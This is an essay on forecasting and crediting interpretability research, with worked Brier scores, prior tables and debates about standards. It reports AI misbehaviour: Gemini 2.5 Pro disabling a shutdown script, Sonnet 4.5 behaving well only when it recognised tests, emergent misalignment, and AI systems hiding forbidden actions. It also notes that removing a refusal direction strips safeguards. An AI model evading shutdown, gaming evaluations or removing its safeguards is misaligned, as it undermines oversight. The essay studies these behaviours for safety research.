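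In interpretability, too, experiments have contradicted claims that sound like common sense. Hase's team found evidence against the claim that editing a fact works best in the layers that store it, since that is where the information is. Heap's team found evidence against the claim that sparse autoencoders get much lower interpretability scores on large random networks than on trained ones, since random networks have learned nothing to interpret.

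### A mouse that looks for cheese

In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer asked the public to predict what the team would find inside a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Turner posted the questions online as TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The network had learned by trial and error, with a reward whenever the mouse reached the cheese. During training the cheese was always in the 25 squares at the top right. The team wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and how the network produced that behavior.

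Some questions had clear answers. One was how likely a linear probe about halfway through the network was to locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Another was whether the team could steer the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations. Other questions depended on the team's judgement, such as whether the network planned towards a single goal "in some reasonable sense".

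The team had already finished its first phase of experiments, and each member had recorded their own predictions along the way. In the post, the team left the probabilities blank for readers, who had not seen the results, to fill in. It promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. Because researchers are less likely to share failures, readers might have taken the team's willingness to share the work as a sign of success, and the team asked them not to.

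The team then found a set of activations halfway through the network that it could use to redirect the mouse. Raising just one of them often sent the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze, though some places were harder to reach. This is a striking degree of control, but "often" is too vague to answer a question about 75% of mazes.

In the post, the team also asked which features of a maze would influence the mouse's choice between the cheese and the top right corner. Their first analysis identified four. In a more careful analysis, Peli Grietzer found strong evidence for two and weak evidence for a third, and concluded that the fourth was a statistical artifact, as the team had suspected. So a forecaster's score could depend on which analysis their answers were checked against.

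### Ten probabilities for one paper

Stephen Casper's forecasts are easier to score. On May 5, 2024, he published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might contain. He went through the list in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* on the day the paper came out. The Manifold prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the full wording of the list.

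The Brier score for a forecast is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. If something has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30.

| What the paper would include | Forecast | Happened | Score |
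|---|---|---|---|
| People inspecting the inputs that activate features | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Using the autoencoder to block abilities it wasn't trained on | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
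| Fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Fixing a new fault that was absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Detecting anomalies without examples of them | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Adversarial training through the autoencoder's features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Editing arbitrary behaviours | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The scores total 0.2226 and average 0.022. The events that happened were exactly those Casper had thought more likely than not. If his probabilities were right and the ten events were independent, this set of outcomes had a 25% chance, or two bits of surprise in total.

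The score is low in large part because of easy questions. Casper had noted in advance that earlier papers had already done the first three things. A forecaster who gave 90% to those three and 10% to the other seven would have scored 0.010, better than Casper, without thinking about any of them individually. Picking those exact numbers takes hindsight, but anyone could have used the rule behind them, that a new paper will mostly do what earlier papers did.

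Casper still felt that the paper had fallen short. He gave it 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74, because the paper did three of the ten things and his probabilities added up to 3.74. But if those probabilities were right, three or fewer would happen about 43% of the time, so chance could easily explain the shortfall. His stronger complaint, that the paper hadn't compared its method with others on a practical task, doesn't depend on the score.

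A commenter questioned one of the outcomes, asking whether the paper's steering experiments qualified as a practical task. Casper replied that he had counted them towards the third prediction but not the sixth, because nobody had shown that steering was competitive with other methods. Counting the sixth as a success would raise his average score from 0.022 to 0.072.

Each forecast also combines the chance that Anthropic would try an experiment with the chance that it would work. A 20% forecast could mean a 40% chance of trying and a 50% chance of success, or a certain attempt with a 20% chance of success. When the paper doesn't contain the experiment, the forecast is scored as correct even though nobody has learned anything about networks. None of the ten predictions covered the finding Anthropic emphasised, that many features were abstract enough to respond to the same idea in several languages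 and in images, so we can't use Casper's list to judge whether that finding was surprising.

He later made eight more predictions, about the next such paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A researcher at Google DeepMind objected that whether they came true would depend on how a team divided its work into papers, and recommended deadlines instead. The Manifold market had a one-year deadline for researchers to achieve at least eight of the original ten things. It resolved to "no" after its creator invited anyone who disagreed to make their case. By then the evidence on autoencoders' practical uses had become unfavorable. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels described their results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

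### A survey about insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes that it didn't mention to the user. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team called this emergent misalignment. The finding is about the model's behaviour, not its internal workings, but the team also asked other people what they expected, which interpretability researchers rarely do.

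Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described this "little survey" to 80,000 Hours. The team asked people to predict the result without telling them that the experiment had already been done, and they didn't expect what it had shown. Evans wasn't aware of any theoretical argument that had predicted it either. He gave no probabilities or number of respondents, so his account supports a general claim that the result was unexpected but can't be used to score the predictions.

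According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by accident, so it had no chance to record its own forecast beforehand. Surveying outsiders solves this problem, because they can still make a real forecast if they haven't heard the result. The Haiku researchers could have done the same before announcing that the model planned its rhymes.

The survey is also useful because the result now has a plausible explanation that makes it sound almost inevitable. Evans suggests that the text a model learns from contains plenty of people who are bad in general, but hardly any who are sneaky about Python code and otherwise good. A model that produces bad code may therefore be more likely to adopt the generally bad character. He adds that nobody fully understands the result.

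How surprised people were in 2025 has little to do with how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the responses.

### Asking before publishing

In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in *Science* that researchers should routinely collect forecasts of their results. Their proposal led to the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers describe a study and experts predict its results.

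One of their arguments concerns studies that find no effect, which journals often regard as uninformative. If experts give an intervention a 70% chance of working and it fails, the failure carries 1.7 bits of surprise, compared with 0.5 bits for a success. The researchers can then show an editor that the result contradicts what experts expected.

Collecting expert predictions in advance suits economics because a field trial has a fixed question and may take a year to answer it. An interpretability experiment may take an afternoon, and the researcher often settles on the question while looking at the data, so waiting for experts before every experiment would be impractical. Surveying them after the result but before publication, as was done for emergent misalignment, would take a few days.

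### Language models as forecasters

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested language models' forecasts with a benchmark called BrainBench. Each of its 200 questions pairs the original abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with a version in which the result was changed. The team measured how well each model predicted each version, word by word, and counted the better-predicted version as the model's choice.

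Fifteen models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. On the topics they knew best, the neuroscientists were right 66.2% of the time. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the result, so they apparently also used the background and methods. The models were also right more often when the difference in surprise between the two versions was larger.

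Forecasts of AI research are more relevant to interpretability. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of tests. The model was right about 52% of the time. It reached 77% after training on 6,000 earlier pairs and with a tool for finding related papers.

On 45 pairs from language research, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%). The majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%), no better than chance, so the system led by seven pairs. Using only the best expert on each topic, identified with the same 45 pairs, raised the human score only to 60%. If specialists do this badly in their own fields, their sense that a result was obvious deserves little weight.

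More recent work suggests that when models forecast results, access to past experiments matters more than which model is used. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how much various changes would improve an AI system. They scored each model's ranking of the changes with a correlation that is 1 when the predicted order is right and 0 when it is unrelated to the real one. Across five settings, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 unaided and 0.77 with records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In one setting the team compared 13 models, and the weakest with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). Training may also matter more than size, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for the task did as well as frontier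 models or better.

Models do much worse when they have to produce the result themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which require a number or a free description. Models from 2025 and earlier got 14–26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they said they were.

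### Could a model supply the prior?

One could describe an experiment to a language model and use the probability it gives for the result as a neutral prior, since a model has no reputation to protect and can answer the same question a thousand times. That probability would measure how surprising the result should have been to someone who had read everything. So far, without real forecasts, judgments of surprise have had to rely on imagining what such a reader would expect.

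A model that seems to predict a result may have already read it. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing how predictable a passage was to a model with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. They found clear signs for the Gettysburg Address, which a model will have seen many times, but not for the BrainBench abstracts. Wen and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 35 ideas whose results nobody had published. Their system was right 63.6% of the time, so it can't have depended only on memory.

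A model trained before the result came out avoids this problem, but for most findings of 2022 and 2023, such models are probably too weak to make good predictions. Getting a prior for the Othello board, for example, would require a model trained on no text from after 2022. Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, and it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

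The question can also reveal the answer, because the person who writes it usually knows the result. Asking whether a model plans its rhymes at the line break suggests that something was found there. A partial check, borrowed from Lazarsfeld, is to ask the predicting model about the finding and its opposite separately. If it gives 80% to "the model plans its rhymes" and 70% to "the model improvises its rhymes", it is agreeing with whichever claim it reads.

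Even an uncontaminated forecast reflects the views in the model's training data. A model trained on the papers of 2023 would have absorbed the view that most neurons are unreadable, and the audits of 2026 would have contradicted its forecasts as much as they contradicted specialists' expectations. Asking several models also isn't equivalent to asking several experts. On BrainBench, largely the same questions were difficult for different models, with a correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. The gap between a model's forecast and the result is therefore a poor estimate of how surprised researchers would have been. Since Wang and colleagues could change a model's forecasts so much by supplying records, anyone who reports such a forecast has to say what information the model was given.

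### Counting the failures

To predict whether a new claim will hold up, a forecaster needs to know how often similar claims fail, but papers seldom report this. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports both its failed and its successful hypotheses. It examines models trained on gene activity in single cells, mainly scGPT. An AI system proposed 141 hypotheses about the shapes in which these models arrange genes, wrote the code to test each one, and used the results to choose the next.

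Of the 111 hypotheses that fell into a single topic, about 27 gave a positive result against their main null model, 21 were inconclusive and 63 were clearly negative. Fewer than 15 hypotheses passed the strictest control, which required a result to beat every type of null model at once.

One of the hypotheses that failed shows why the choice of control matters. scGPT's representations of genes contained more loops than shuffled versions did in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 layers for the other two datasets. The system then randomly rewired the network of neighbouring genes while keeping the number of neighbours each gene had. Against this null model, none of 24 tests found more loops than chance would produce.

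With the failures included, about one in four hypotheses succeeded against an ordinary control and, by Kendiukhov's estimate, roughly one in ten against the strictest. A reader who saw only the 27 positive results would think that such hypotheses usually work. These rates are a rough starting point, because the system kept returning to ideas that had already worked and the hypotheses weren't independent. The system also recorded no probabilities before any of the 141 tests, although a system that writes its own experiments could easily have done so.

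## How a field should give credit

A field must decide how much credit to give findings that survive strict controls, as a few of Kendiukhov's hypotheses about gene models did. These decisions influence what people work on next, because credit brings citations, jobs and funding. People arguing about interpretability have appealed to four standards: how surprising a finding is, whether it confirms by measurement what people had only suspected, who reported it first, and whether it beats simple methods at a practical task.

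### Surprise

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for rewarding surprise. He held that evidence supports a theory only if the theory made a risky prediction, one that people wouldn't otherwise have expected. His best-known example was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. Astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919, and a result near the Newtonian figure would have counted heavily against Einstein's theory.

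Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague, applied a similar test to whole research programmes. He thought a programme makes progress when it predicts new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerates when its supporters only adjust it to fit what others have found.

Both philosophers were praising predictions. A result that astonishes the team that found it isn't a successful prediction. By the philosophers' standard, the linear representation in Othello-GPT deserves more credit than the neuron that responds to cats and cars, because Chris Olah had predicted the linear representation on record.

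Surprise also attracts attention for reasons that have little to do with truth. In *That's Interesting!* (1971), the sociologist Murray Davis argued that theorists become famous because their theories are interesting, whether or not they are true. An interesting theory, he wrote, denies something its audience takes for granted. It might claim that what seems to be a single thing is really a mixture, or the reverse. The cat and car neuron has been described in both ways, first as a mixture of unrelated things and then as a detector of V shapes, and the two descriptions can't both be right.

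In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats. More surprising results held up less often, though the correlation was weak (about −0.24).

Bayes' rule predicts this pattern even if every researcher is honest and careful. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time, which is its power, and reports a non-existent effect 5% of the time. The probability that a positive result is true is then

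P(true | positive) = 0.8 × prior / (0.8 × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

The table applies this to 1,000 hypotheses at each of three priors. The last column gives the chance that a second, identical experiment would also be positive.

| Prior | True hypotheses with a positive result | False hypotheses with a positive result | Positive results that are true | Chance that a repeat succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
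| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% | 76% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 53% |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% | 15% |

At a prior of 10%, more than a third of the positive results are false. Such a result still changes beliefs more than an expected one, raising the probability by 54 points, compared with 44 at a prior of 50%. A second independent success would raise the probability from 64% to 97%, so surprising findings should be among the first that other teams try to repeat.

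The 5% false positive rate is probably too low for interpretability. Researchers often choose the layer, the prompts and the measure after looking at some of the data, and random networks can pass tests meant to detect learned structure. If 30% of false hypotheses passed, a positive result for a hypothesis with a 10% prior would be correct only 23% of the time.

Rewarding surprise also conflicts with the aim of explaining things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a good explanation lets us say why a phenomenon was to be expected. If interpretability succeeds, its results should become less surprising over time. A field that rewarded only surprise would then give researchers less credit as their theories improved.

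### Turning a hunch into a fact

Cammarata presented his essay on neurons as an informal working hypothesis, and kept its 90% figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without a number. Tigges and colleagues then did the slower work of measuring how many neurons a model needs and how well descriptions of those neurons predict their activity, using random directions as a baseline. Readers of the essay already knew roughly what the paper would conclude, but the paper gave outsiders something definite to check, and inneratom-ai could repeat its measurement on other models.

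Confirmation is most valuable when other work depends on the result. Suppose a method relies on ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is only 35%. If a separate experiment with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate supports each assumption, each becomes 99.3% likely, and the chance that all ten are true rises to 93%. None of the ten results would be surprising, but together they make the method much safer to use.

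Almost any finding can meet this standard. Researchers had reasonable arguments both for neurons shared between concepts and for neurons dedicated to one, so a team that found either could claim to have confirmed a long-held suspicion. A study should get credit as a confirmation only if it could have come out the other way and it adds something the hunch lacked, such as the size of an effect or its limits. Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data qualifies, because the team had predicted the opposite result.

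Measuring something precisely isn't enough if the metric is wrong. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn criticise papers that define a metric, claim it tracks some property of interest, and then measure the metric with great care. In an example from their own team, summary statistics made a new way of training dictionaries look promising until the researchers inspected the features and realised the statistics were misleading.

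### Who was first

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists fight over priority because recognition for original work is the main reward that science offers. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that a second team making the same discovery adds little, because society benefits from it only once. The rule also encourages scientists to spread out over different approaches, since they are less likely to be first when many others are trying the same one.

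Strevens's argument works best if everyone hears about the first discovery. In interpretability, people often didn't hear about it, because NLP and mechanistic researchers published in different places. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. In the narrowest cultural sense, research is mechanistic if it comes from the community that uses the word, so the "first mechanistic study" of a topic may be first only within that community. For example, in 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues traced gender bias in GPT-2 by replacing its internal activations with those from a different prompt. Many mechanistic researchers later called this kind of experiment activation patching.

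A team that rediscovers something shouldn't get credit for discovering it. But if the team hadn't seen the original, its work is an unusually clean replication, because the earlier result couldn't have influenced its choices. The priority rule gives no credit for such replications, and it also discourages people from repeating experiments on purpose.

Cammarata's essay led to its own priority dispute in October 2026, when critics complained that Transluce had already shown that neurons are readable. Before the essay, Arora's team at Transluce had found small circuits for verb agreement, and Dami Choi and colleagues there had published automated descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. Choi's team built on the 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started.

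The complaint is fair about the practical message, because Transluce had already shown that researchers could label neurons on a large scale and build small circuits from them. But the essay also tried to explain why neurons had seemed unreadable, using evidence from retraining InceptionV1 and from following neurons as they developed, and it withdrew the field's best-known examples. The Transluce studies don't cover those points.

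In November, Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare than many had assumed. All these teams could say they had shown that neurons are readable, but they had established different things. A priority dispute like this can't be settled until both sides agree on which claim they are arguing about.

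### Better than the simplest method

In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that reverse engineering wasn't yet useful for anything outside interpretability, and Nanda basically agreed. The sceptics were still willing to support the research while it lagged behind other methods, provided that someone eventually compared it with those methods. They likened this support to a government's industrial policy.

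One participant suggested watching whether neurons associated with deception or murder activate when a model answers an innocent question. Someone replied that a probe trained to detect those things would probably work better and wouldn't require any assumption about neurons or autoencoder features.

The participants also listed questions that interpretability might try to answer, including why models refuse requests, why they hallucinate and whether they plan. A sceptic said they would be "shocked and very impressed" if it answered any of these, by a strict definition of success. Within two years, Arditi's team had found a direction that controls refusal, and Anthropic had published evidence on planning and false answers in Haiku. It isn't clear that either result would have met the strict definition. For refusal, one proposed test was to use an explanation to construct innocent-looking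 requests that the model would refuse. Arditi's team found its direction by subtracting averages, so the result supports the sceptics' advice to try simple methods at least as much as it supports reverse engineering.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) were harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describing the returns on a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent". They list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 searching for the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that handled a single task. The parts they found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

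Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that the goal is achievable. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, where the risks often are.

This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time, since people can use an encyclopedia without memorising it. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, which studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to change how a model behaves. Hendrycks helped develop it, so the article isn't a neutral comparison. The refusal direction is also close to this approach, so part of the disagreement is about which successes count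 as mechanistic.

By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved towards the sceptics' position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. They recommend that most projects start from a goal that matters for safety and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning.

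The team thought its own work on sparse autoencoders showed the need for this. It had spent much of 2024 on them and made them more accurate at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be for any particular purpose. The team felt it had learned far more from practical tests.

Their main example of useful interpretability came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders were no better than simple steering for this purpose.

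In another case, the simplest method was to read the model's written reasoning and change its prompt, without looking inside the model. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt included an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

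In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The critic had left interpretability out of a list of safety problems in 2021, which is some evidence of early doubt and deserves some credit. But leaving a topic off a list doesn't predict any particular result or give a probability, so it is much weaker evidence of foresight than a recorded forecast.

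Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science.

Much of this shift comes from new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. A lab can change its priorities for these reasons without concluding that its earlier discoveries were unimportant.

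Judging research by its usefulness has drawbacks too. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that interpretability is expensive and has to compete with methods that don't require looking inside a model. The research that continues will be whatever does best on the chosen tasks, which may not be the research that produces understanding. The tasks can also mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that only responds when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score and still miss any model that deceives people more carefully.

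### Discoveries without a score

Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, published in 1665, would have done badly on a practical benchmark. Olah and Jermyn use them to argue that a young science often makes its most important discoveries by looking. People could count white blood cells only after they knew that cells existed. Similarly, a nineteenth-century physicist comparing theories of why the Sun shines would have missed the right one, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions.

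To judge whether such an observation is real, Olah and Jermyn look for a "signal of structure", a pattern so complex and detailed that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. The cells Hooke saw under a microscope qualify, even if he also looked at hundreds of dull things and didn't report them. In their view, the pattern of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 also qualifies. They add that researchers must rule out every other source of the structure. Saliency maps can fail this test because their detail may come from the input image.

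This is a good defence of observations, but not of the explanations people attach to them. The connections from the car detector to the dog neurons in InceptionV1 exist, so observing them deserves credit whether or not the explanation was right. Cammarata and Olah's explanation of what the connections were for needed a separate test, and Cammarata now thinks it was wrong.

A related argument is that nobody can foresee the uses of basic science. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since a few breakthroughs may matter more than many small improvements.

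The DeepMind team concedes that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they expect the field to do too much, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most. They recommend setting a time limit in advance, and they aim to see within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

The best example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't fit this advice very well. The team that uncovered Sonnet 4.5's hidden misbehaviour, led by Jack Lindsey, usually starts with an interesting question and follows its curiosity. According to the paper, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way. The DeepMind team considers this group unusually successful and doesn't expect that most researchers can work the same way. Still, the example suggests that a practical test can be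 a good way to judge a finished project even if it shouldn't guide every step.

### Predicting an AI's thoughts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, sets a more demanding standard than any of these. He holds that people who understood an AI could predict its thoughts in advance. This standard would rule out explanations that sound convincing only because the people giving them have already seen what the AI did.

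The demand is too strong if taken literally. Yudkowsky himself pointed out in 2008 that anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player would be at least as good at chess. Programmers understand chess engines well enough to build and repair them, but they usually can't predict an engine's next move without running it. Predicting a large model's exact thoughts might likewise require doing all the model's computation.

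It is more reasonable to ask that an explanation predict something specific its authors haven't yet observed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They also want an explanation's steps to match the model's internal steps, because two different algorithms can give the same answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts testing such a prediction as a proxy task, as long as understanding the phenomenon serves a larger goal.

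Some existing findings meet this weaker requirement. One is the formula for modular addition. Another is the account of how Haiku plans its rhymes, which correctly implied that inserting a new word at the line break would often change the ending.

### Two findings, two rankings

The modular addition algorithm and the refusal direction show how much the choice of standard matters.

| Standard | Modular addition algorithm | Refusal direction |
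|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Specialists could have guessed that the network used waves | Few would have guessed that one direction was enough in all 13 models |
| Confirmation | A formula explained 95% of the variation in one network's scores | The same procedure worked in five families of models |
| Priority | The first full account of how a trained network does this task | Others had already steered models and studied directions for harmlessness |
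| Usefulness | None outside research | Turns refusal off without any further training |
| Specific predictions | Gives a score for every possible answer | Says little about which requests a model will refuse |

The refusal direction ranks higher on surprise and usefulness, and the addition algorithm ranks higher on priority and specific predictions. The gap is smaller on confirmation, because the refusal result covers more models but the formula for addition fits its network more closely.

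The ranking to use depends on the decision. A company that wants to control its models has good reason to prefer the refusal result. Someone who wants to know whether people can ever fully understand a trained network learns more from the modular addition result, even though the task has no practical need for a transformer.

Usefulness also depends on who uses the result. Anyone with a model's weights can remove the refusal direction, so the finding is useful both to safety researchers and to people who want a model without safeguards.
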